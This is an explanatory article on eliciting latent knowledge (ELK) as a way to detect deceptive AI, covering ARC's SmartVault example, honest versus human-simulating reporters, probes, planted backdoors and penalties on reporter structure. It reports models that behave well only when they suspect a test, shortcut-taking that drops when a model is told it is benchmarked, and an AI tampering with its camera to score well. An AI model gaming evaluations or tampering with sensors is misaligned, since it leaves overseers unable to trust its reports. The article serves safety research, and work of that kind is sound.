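# Eliciting latent knowledge as an alternative to full interpretability for detecting deceptive AI models

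## The detection problem before 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, even when nobody can check the answer. Researchers study it partly to detect deceptive models, which behave well under inspection and may behave differently afterwards. Full interpretability is an older and more ambitious approach, in which researchers try to explain a model's computation so completely that a person could see any deception in it.

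The ELK problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) that ARC would work on intent alignment, the goal of training models to be helpful and honest.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. A text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers, adds an offset and applies a simple function to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In symbols, layer *i* computes

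a_i = f(W_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_(i−1) is the list arriving from the layer below. The numbers in W and b are the network's weights. They stay the same from one input to the next once training ends, and a large model can have trillions of them. The numbers in a are its activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Roughly, the weights hold what the network has learned, and the activations are its working on the case at hand.

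A training program, not a person, sets the network's weights. They start out random. The program runs the network on one example after another and computes a loss, which measures how far the output was from the wanted one. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent. For a language model, the wanted output is at first the next word of an existing text. In later stages, people or other models rate whole answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

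The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, so two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways get the same loss. For example, suppose the training data consist of the inputs 0 and 1, with correct outputs 0 and 1 respectively. The rules "return *x*" and "return *x* squared" both fit these data perfectly, but for the input 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 100. The loss would not distinguish the two rules after any amount of further training on 0 and 1.

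The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more vivid version in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Engineers reward a robot for putting strawberries in a metal bucket. If strawberries are the only red things around during training, and the bucket is the brightest, the robot may learn to throw red things at bright things. It picks strawberries perfectly until it meets a person with a red nose near a streetlight. Alexander also imagined a system that has learned never to kill humans except on one particular date. Both rules fit all the training data, but the second is less worrying. An exception for a single date makes a rule more complicated, and training tends to favour simpler rules, so there is some reason to expect the system to learn the rule without the exception. That reasoning doesn't help with the robot, because "throw red things at bright things" is about as simple as the intended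 rule.

### Deceptive models

A deceptive model here means one that behaves well when it expects to be checked so that it can act differently later, or one that says things it internally represents as false. The second kind of deception requires no long-term plan. Alexander gives the example of a language model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens after a mirror breaks, but calls this a superstition when asked directly whether it is true. The model has learned to continue text the way text usually continues, so it uses the true answer only when the text calls for it.

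Testing can miss a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. Suppose a company trains a model to write software, then gives it 10,000 test tasks and searches each result for security holes. Training could have produced a network that writes secure code, or one that does so only when a check seems likely and otherwise leaves a hole it can use later. If the second network can tell the tests from real work, both networks pass every test. Another 10,000 tasks of the same kind would not distinguish them, and the company has no failures to train against.

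Training could make the problem worse. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argued that an AI whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable system towards such a goal, the good scores would reinforce the shift, and further training might make the system smarter without correcting its goal. Christiano presented this as a possibility. The argument's weak point used to be its assumption that a model could recognise a test.

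That assumption now has a good deal of support. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure comes from a single pre-release test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The site also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task.

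A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it, and there is less evidence for the change in behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described running another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, used only one environment, and called the result very tentative, but a change in this direction would make a model look better in tests than it otherwise is.

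*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement Anthropic made with tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, those readings connected the model's awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objected that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, a good test result from such a model is hard to interpret.

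### The hope of reading the network

If a model's outputs cannot show whether it is deceptive, the obvious alternative is to look inside it. Around 2019 the most developed case for doing so came from Chris Olah, who then led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger (2019) set out this case in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, but stressed that the account was an interpretation. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions for a machine, and Olah hoped to do the reverse, turning a network's weights into code that a person could follow. The result might be as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas most interpretability work only approximated what a network did in particular cases. Olah was optimistic because networks seemed to learn meaningful features.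 For instance, the Clarity team had found that image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. The Circuits articles, which began to appear in the online journal *Distill* in 2020, continued this work by tracing how features combine into larger pieces of computation.

Olah saw auditing as the main use for such tools. Before releasing a model, its developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and train another. To measure progress, the Clarity team played what it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to work out the exact alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Existing methods might find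 such a change by luck, but Olah wanted methods that would find it reliably. The idea was that applying the same methods to a model of unknown character would reveal any deception in its code.

To rule out deception, though, the account of the network would have to be nearly complete. Suppose an explanation covers 99% of what a network does, measured by how well it reproduces the outputs on ordinary inputs. That would be excellent for most engineering purposes, but the explanation could still omit a rule such as "leave a security hole when nobody is checking". Because the rule has no effect on ordinary test inputs, the explanation would score 99% whether or not the network contained it. Leading interpretability teams later retreated from the aim of producing an account complete enough to rule out deception.

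Interpretability also requires a reader who can recognise deception. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because their muddled concepts would give way to crisp ones. Around human level, Olah expected them to start becoming harder to read, as their concepts stayed crisp but grew increasingly alien. Hubinger thought that AI assistance for the human overseer might offset this. But Hubinger's account of auditing already made a large exception for AIs that were actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. The 2019 case is therefore fairly persuasive for ordinary faults, such as a model that has learned to rely on the wrong cue, but it was much closer to a hope for deceptive models.

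### Probes, backdoors and detector scores

Researchers also had tools that asked for much less than a full account. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand statements, each labelled true or false, and records the activations *a* at some layer. The researcher then fits a set of numbers *w* and an offset *b* so that

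p = σ(w · a + b)

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights do not change. If the probe then works on statements it has never seen, the activations must contain some information that goes with truth.

It is still unclear what that information is, because a probe is itself a trained model and has the same problem as the strawberry robot. If every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, then "true" and "widely believed" fit the data equally well. The two differ on matters people are wrong about, which is where a probe would be most useful.

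Testing any detector of this sort requires models with a known hidden fault. Researchers usually make their own by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model that only a special input triggers. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it inserts a flaw. Someone who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it by testing. Because the experimenters planted the behaviour, they know which outputs a detector should flag. But a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would have a trigger that nobody chose, perhaps its own estimate of whether anyone was watching, and its internals might look quite different from those of a model with a planted phrase.

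The usual score for a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Suppose two deceptive answers receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, the detector ranks all but 0.4 and 0.6 correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

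A detector with a high AUROC can still be of limited use when deception is rare. At a given threshold, a detector might catch 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, which would be a strong result for most classifiers. If a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive, this detector catches 95 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Someone then has to review all the flagged answers, and the reviewers may be no better able than before to tell which ones are deceptive.

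### Average performance and the worst case

An AUROC also measures average performance only on the models and inputs tested, so a good score is informative only about similar models and inputs. A worst-case guarantee means that a method works whatever form the network's internal reasoning takes. It must hold for every network that training might produce, including one whose concepts no probe has been tested on and one whose deceptive behaviour has not yet appeared.

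ARC chose the second standard. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that they feared methods that work for human-level AI but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop others. Any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail in this way, and clear warnings might come only when the danger was close. They therefore rejected a method once they could describe a single coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. This standard is demanding but weaker than mathematical proof, because a method passes if people have tried hard to find a counterexample and have not succeeded.

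Christiano and colleagues also thought that designing an algorithm for the worst case might be easier than designing one for practice, because they could quickly test ideas on greatly simplified examples without waiting for experiments on messy real systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that this approach may entirely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. For example, a probe that fails on some conceivable network might work well on every network anyone actually builds, but ARC would still reject it under the worst-case rule.

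## The 2021 report: getting a model to say what it knows

In December 2021 ARC applied its worst-case standard to getting honest answers to simple questions from a model, a much smaller goal than explaining a whole network. Christiano and colleagues developed the problem through a story about a diamond in a guarded building.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that can work together to stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room on camera but doesn't know how to operate all the devices, so an AI operates them.

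The core of this AI is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search program tries many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

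This works well as long as good videos come from good outcomes. But the search includes plans that are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of them might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or make the camera show a recording. The predicted video for such a plan looks perfect, so the plan gets a high rating. The search program picks whichever plan scores best, and it can pick one of these without any wish to deceive the owner, because tampering with the camera may be an easier way to score well than stopping the thief.

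More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them. A more capable system might find plans that fool every camera, so the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending a guard to look at the room has the same weakness, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

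The owner could also use the predictor to catch tampering. Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a fake. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must account for the swap somewhere in its computation. The fact that the diamond is gone is then latent knowledge, which means the predictor uses it but doesn't state it in its output. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer based on that knowledge, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

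To get such answers, Christiano and colleagues added a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. They pictured the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into a video. The reporter takes the result of the first stage and a question, and outputs an answer.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens. It sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but only in ways anyone would notice. People label each case, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI chooses the plans. This seemed plausible at first, because the predictor already contains the information about what is happening, and putting that information into words may be the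 most natural way to answer.

### Two reporters with the same score

To see whether this training could fail, Christiano and colleagues needed a definite picture of how the predictor works inside. They supposed that it uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable depends directly on the ones whose arrows point to it (its parents). The probability of any complete set of values is

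P(x_1, ..., x_n) = P(x_1 | parents of x_1) × ... × P(x_n | parents of x_n)

For example, whether the camera shows a diamond may depend on whether there is a diamond in the room and whether someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the video so far and the actions), computes the probabilities of all the others, and reads off the rest of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in those probabilities.

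The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter would find the points where the diamond is, check which of the person's categories they fall under, and answer accordingly. Christiano and colleagues called this reporter the direct translator.

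The human simulator is a reporter that computes what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, including the predicted part. It uses only these inputs and ignores most of what the predictor has inferred.

The difference is easy to write down. Let *w* stand for a complete possible course of events, and let P_AI(*w*) be the probability the predictor gives it. The direct translator's probability that the diamond is in the room is

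Σ_w P_AI(w) × [1 if the diamond is in the room in w, otherwise 0]

while the human simulator's is

Σ_w P_AI(w) × P_H(the diamond is in the room | the video in w)

where P_H is the probability a person would assign after watching the video. Christiano and colleagues wrote out a pair of reporters like this in code for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. In their example, the predictor reasons about individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of larger objects that move around the grid.

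Suppose the predictor gives a 97% probability that a plan will end with the diamond stolen and a recording playing on the camera. The direct translator reports a 3% chance that the diamond is still there. Before seeing the video, a person might put the chance of theft at 10% and think that only one thief in a thousand could fake the video. After seeing a diamond on screen, this person would put the chance of theft at (0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9), or about 1 in 9,000. The human simulator therefore reports that the diamond is almost certainly safe.

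In training, a weak AI runs the vault and people can always tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answers. They have the same loss, just as the rules "return *x*" and "return *x* squared" would if tested only on the inputs 0 and 1. Gradient descent might still favour one of them, but nothing in the labels would make it favour the honest one.

Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and a convincing fake fools them in ten, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator's truthful answers contradict ten of them. Christiano and colleagues suggested several remedies, including penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. Developers could also find the few examples that push the reporter hardest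 towards simulation and check their labels again. The report mostly set the issue aside, though, because the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved versions of both points. They defined an honest answer as the one most probable under the model's own picture of the world. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and they follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable models may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

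The result for perfect labels depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Gradient descent does have biases, such as a tendency to favour simpler rules, and the theorem does not settle whether they would favour honesty. It does show that an argument for honesty must rely on something beyond correct answers in training. Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the model and people share the same set of variables. That leaves out the 2021 report's main concern, that a model may represent the world in quite different terms from people.

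The name "human simulator" can be misleading, because it suggests a reporter that wants to please people. The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the reporter needs no such aim. It works out answers for itself, much as a person would, and so fails on questions that are too hard for a person. A reporter could also reason somewhat differently from people, and do slightly better, without looking up the answer in the predictor. In this view, training has to produce a reporter with the right structure. The two names are still used, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies them to language models.

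Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that real networks don't work like Bayes nets, but thought that a real predictor would probably do something similar at least some of the time. They also saw no reason why a messier network would make honesty easier to train. If a method fails even when the predictor's reasoning is as orderly as a Bayes net, someone who expects it to work on a real network needs to explain why the messiness would help. The researchers had tried other simple models of reasoning, such as logical deduction, and found similar counterexamples.

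### The builder and the breaker

The failure of the obvious method is one round of a game that ARC used for all its research on the problem. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder names the reporter that training ought to find in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder can object that the situation contradicts itself or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find a new situation; otherwise, the builder has to find a new method.

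Some bad reporters are too artificial to count, such as one that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it always says "banana". Christiano and colleagues expected realistic training to avoid such a rule, which resembles Alexander's exception for a single date.

The breaker also has to show that the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better, which involves several claims:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
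- The answer is plainly wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away is a clear case of theft. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is unclear whether the diamond is still the same one, so a wrong answer wouldn't count.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

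The human simulator meets all these conditions in the SmartVault. The model predicts a convincing fake, so it predicts that a diamond will appear on screen. It can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "room". Yet the reporter's answer is that the diamond is still there.

These rules let the players settle most rounds without a theory of knowledge. The players usually leave the details of both the proposed method and the counterexample vague, as mathematicians do with informal proofs, but either player can ask for more precision. The obvious weakness of this procedure is that it ultimately relies on a person's intuition about what the model "really knew". That matters little when the failure is as blatant as the one in the SmartVault. It would matter more if a proposed method failed only in unclear cases, though Christiano and colleagues would have counted such a method as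 major progress.

### Better training data

The obvious method gets all its labels from people watching a video, so a reporter can match the labels by imitating those people. One natural response is to get labels from someone who knows more than the video shows.

For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates this observer disagrees with the operator's correct label, while the direct translator matches it.

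The breaker responds with a thorough simulator, a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer who checks all one hundred weaknesses. The operator made the plan using human concepts, so a sufficiently thorough person could recognise it. The thorough simulator would miss the tampering only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. The two reporters give different answers only when a stronger AI finds an attack outside human understanding, which the direct translator would report but the thorough simulator would not. For example, the AI might corrupt the computer's memory through a property of transistors that nobody knows about.

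The builder could then try to extend human understanding with AI assistants. These might help people make discoveries, run experiments and check arguments, so that the operator could plan and label more advanced attacks. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these proposals work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

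The counterexample in this case arises because ARC wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the SmartVault's AI in the first place. Gradient descent can adopt any change that improves the predictions, whereas the assistants have to find improvements that people can understand, so the same amount of computation may produce different knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the system that explains could take far more computation. In that case the predictor would contain knowledge that the assistants cannot discover within the limit on computation, and the bad reporter could imitate the best-informed person possible within that limit.

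This counterexample is less solid than the one about the thorough observer, because nobody has shown that gradient descent has such an advantage. The report acknowledged that a builder might win by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but it wasn't clear how to make that argument.

If gradient descent is efficient, people could try using it to improve their own understanding of the world. A speculative method called imitative generalization searches for the change to people's beliefs that would let them, with AI help, make the best predictions. People would then adopt the change and use their new understanding to label the data. In the best case, they would know as much as the predictor.

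The most accurate description of the world might not refer to diamonds. ARC called this problem ontology mismatch, in which the model represents the world in terms that don't match human concepts. People who adopted such a description could predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to answer a question about a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the program that simulates our universe, along with a way to turn it into video. People could watch themselves in the video and look for the parts of the program that correspond to everyday objects. Discovering the program's rules through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching the program to familiar things might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. However, nobody had a procedure for recognising the right match for every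 possible program, and a simple search for any match that fits the labels could return the human simulator again.

The easiest mismatches to imagine come from physics, such as a model that represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found these useful as examples but unlikely in practice. They were much more worried about messy mismatches, in which a network relies on patterns that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. They already recognised some of the structure in large language models, but there was a lot they didn't recognise. They accepted that these models might use mostly human concepts. The counterexample therefore shows only that better data can't guarantee an honest reporter, not how often real models have such a mismatch.

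After these rounds, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) largely gave up on solving the problem with data alone. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for outside ideas, advised people to look at the network's structure as well as its behaviour, but did not rule out a clever test that would make cheating too computationally difficult. The rest of the 2021 report considers penalties on the reporter's structure, such as its complexity or running time, and gives a counterexample to each.

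### What would count as success

The report also states the problem more formally. It starts from a model M with weights θ, a loss L, and a training procedure that finds weights θ* with a low loss. This is the model a developer would build without trying to make it answer questions honestly. A solution consists of a modified model M+, which can answer a question after producing its usual output, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The trained M+ must meet these conditions:

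- It runs in about the same time as the original model.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the original model's.
- When someone asks a question *Q*, it never gives an answer *A* that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another answer *A′*.

The last condition depends on what it means for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition, so they listed features that together strongly suggest knowledge. In the SmartVault example, the question of whether the diamond is present must have a clear meaning, both in the case at hand and in training, and its two possible answers must be very different. The diamond's presence must have effects that people roughly understand. The model must know how people use the relevant words, and it must answer correctly in cases that people can judge.

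The remaining features concern the network's computation. The best forecast for the original task must depend on whether the diamond is there. Some feature of the computation must reliably track the diamond, and this must be part of why the model gets a low loss. This feature must also be helping the model in the case at hand, so that its forecast is more accurate in the real world than it would be in a world where the reporter's answer was true.

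A successful probe is not enough to meet these requirements. A probe can show that some activations correlate with the diamond's presence, but the network might not use that correlation. By contrast, a model that forecasts a convincing fake is clearly using the information that the real diamond is gone.

The third condition requires much less than full interpretability. It covers only questions that people already understand, and the model doesn't have to explain how anything happened. Suppose a thief removes the diamond using physics that nobody knows. An honest reporter must say that the diamond is gone, but if someone asks how, it may answer "by chance" or "something beyond your understanding happened". A full account of the network would have to include its reasoning about the new physics, and someone would have to understand enough of that reasoning to recognize the theft.

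In other ways the guarantee is harder to achieve, because it has to hold for any network that training might produce and it has to be inexpensive. If a team spent ten years explaining one model completely, it would have achieved full interpretability for that model but wouldn't have solved ELK. Expense matters because if honest models are far more expensive than ordinary ones, someone may build the ordinary ones anyway. The two goals also share a difficulty, because a person who reads a network directly still has to decide which interpretation is correct.

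### Why plain answers might be enough

ARC's version of the problem is narrow elicitation, which means getting right answers only to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can settle the hard questions themselves later. If things are going well, it should also be obvious whether people are alive and healthy, and if that becomes difficult to answer, something has already gone wrong.

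The most important answers are about why things look normal. Suppose a camera shows a happy person at home. Usually, the person is there, living an ordinary life. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the person might be an actor, or tiny computers might be controlling some of the person's neurons. In these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. An honest model must distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, even if it can't describe the others in terms people would understand.

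The report tests this idea on several puzzles. In one, an AI that sees the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no notion of a lasting chair. If someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should still say yes when the chair looks the same simply because nothing has happened to it. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, that explanation would be plainly wrong.

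Another puzzle shows what narrow elicitation leaves out. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. When Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, people expect no explanation beyond randomness, so the model needn't mention the machines. When Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says Paris, people assume he remembered it. If a machine worked out the answer and made him say it, the model must not tell them he answered from memory.

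Because of this gap, a clever plan could look like random noise. Christiano and colleagues imagined a ten-second advertisement designed so carefully that a person who sees it will decide, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years would look wrong, so the plain questions would reveal nothing. The proposed defence is to compare many possible futures in which the person sees different advertisements. If the person ends up caring about paperclips only after seeing this one, their judgement in the other futures should count for more. But the AI would then have to say what would have happened in situations that never arose, and Christiano and colleagues accept that this might remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

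Christiano and colleagues also sketched how people could use plain answers to guide an AI's decisions about the distant future. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and chooses the one they would most trust to make decisions. They might rule out a version who had missed a meal or suffered an injury. The chosen version then chooses a version for the following day in the same way, and so on, until a much wiser version judges the AI's plan. The AI would have to predict all these choices. Small errors could build up, but the report argues that people run much the same risk whenever they make choices that shape who they will become.

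The case for plain answers is stronger for concrete harms, such as theft, sabotage or a hidden security flaw in a program, than for slow influence on what people want. The report offers a plan for dealing with that influence, but several parts of it are unsolved.

### Deceptive models and the odds of success

The SmartVault questions are about the diamond and the camera, not about whether the AI is lying. A solution would therefore expose deception indirectly. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond will be gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding the model's motives.

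Even if people used honest answers to reward a new AI for good behaviour, training could still produce a model that behaved well until deployment and then sought power. Christiano and colleagues thought the techniques needed to solve ELK would probably apply directly to this problem, because in both cases several networks have the same loss and developers need some other way to favour the honest one. Imitative generalization might also let people learn what a deceptive model knows without training the model itself.

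The report mostly set aside learned optimizers, which are networks that search for good plans or train new models while they run. For example, a predictor given a view of a room might quickly train a small model of how the objects in it move. This inner model could have its own latent knowledge, so the reporter would need an inner reporter to read it. Training might instead produce a reporter that builds an inner human simulator, because the inner simulator's answers would also match the labels. To prevent this, the inner training process would have to solve ELK too.

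Christiano and colleagues had some preliminary ideas for handling learned optimizers, but couldn't say whether this would be easy once they had solved ontology mismatch or would turn out to be most of the difficulty. They expected that the practical measures they would use in an emergency, such as training many different reporters and acting on a warning of tampering from any of them, would almost certainly fail for large learned optimizers. This is a serious gap for detecting deception, because the models that worried people most, those that recognise tests and plan around them, are probably learned optimizers.

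The report was nevertheless fairly optimistic. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the outlook. His co-authors held different views, but together they expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

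The contest drew 197 proposals in early 2022, and the Alignment Research Center reported in *ELK prize results* that it would pay out $274,000. It was surprised by the quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that, in November 2026, Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That estimate was about current methods, whereas his 50% in 2021 was about whether a solution to ELK exists at all.

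## Strategies that use the network's internals, and how each fails

No matter how much people improve the training data, a well-informed human simulator may match the direct translator on every labelled question. A method that uses only the answers then cannot distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked at how a reporter computes its answers: how many weights it needs, how long it runs and which parts of the predictor it reads.

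Each of their proposals changes what training minimises. In place of the loss on the answers alone, training minimises

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty measures some feature of the reporter's structure and λ sets how much it counts. Researchers call such a penalty a regulariser. If the labels contain no errors, the two reporters have the same answer loss, so the penalty decides between them. Suppose λ is 0.1 and both answer losses are zero, while the penalty is 40 for the direct translator and 60 for the human simulator. The totals are then 4 and 6, and training favours the honest reporter. With the penalties the other way round, training would favour the dishonest one, which is worse than having no penalty and leaving the result open. ARC therefore needed a penalty that comes out lower for the direct translator whatever the predictor is like, and the breaker's task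 was to describe a predictor for which it comes out higher.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, including every concept and the relations among them, while the direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. The translator seems to need fewer weights, so developers could favor it by penalizing the reporter's complexity, measured for instance by the sum of its squared weights. They could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of its model of people.

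However, the size of the translator depends on how the predictor represents the world. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator is small. If it represents molecules, the translator must specify which arrangements of molecules count as a person, and it must be larger still if the predictor represents atoms or fields. The simulator's size depends only on the people it simulates, so for a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

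In the Game of Life example, people know one type of object as something that covers 13 cells and travels in a straight line at a fixed speed. To answer questions about it, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of live cells and search the grid for it. This is easy with 13 cells. If the object had 13 million cells, the translator would have to store and check all of them, but the people's rule for how the object moves would barely get longer. Translation can therefore need more weights and more running time than simulation.

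Christiano and colleagues accepted that the physics example is not very realistic, and that nobody could extend it forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they thought it plausible that translation would be complicated even for networks that already existed in 2021. So a complexity penalty should help with small predictors that use familiar concepts, but it would start to favour the wrong reporter once predictors reached some unknown size.

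### Running time

Penalizing running time might favor the direct translator, which can look an answer up, over a human simulator, which has to work through a person's picture of the world to answer even one question. A huge predictor is again a problem, because if it has 10^13 variables and most answers depend on many of them, just reading them is slow. But the translator now has an advantage that may grow with the predictor, since it can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what happened, while the simulator has to start again from the video.

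The breaker replies that the simulator only has to reason well enough for the questions in training. Decrypting a message, for example, would take it impossibly long, but the predictor can't read the message either, so the direct translator would do no better on that question. The penalty would need training questions that are very hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's state. Translation would also have to take less computation on those questions than any other shortcut.

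Nobody had a method for finding such questions, but Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out that some clever set of questions would work. The approach could also help even if honesty were not the best strategy overall. If the fastest reporter had to translate as one step among several, it would contain a direct translator, and finding any task that requires one might be the hardest part of the problem.

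### Reading the predictor early

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on it seems suspicious, since the facts about the diamond should appear earlier in the computation. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. They added a penalty for the reporter's own running time, because otherwise it could read only the raw inputs and redo all the predictor's work itself.

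Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera at nine o'clock and takes the diamond, and the screen tears at ten. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone using only the computation up to nine o'clock. The human simulator also needs the computation up to ten, because what a person would conclude depends on the screen tearing, so the penalty favours the honest translator in this case.

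Penalising the reporter's computation time fails if a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still take it. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would finish sooner than an honest reporter, which has to work out whether the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing errors, the penalty favours it. The SmartVault's search might then settle on plans in which the tampering comes before the decision to steal, since the reporter would say the diamond is safe.

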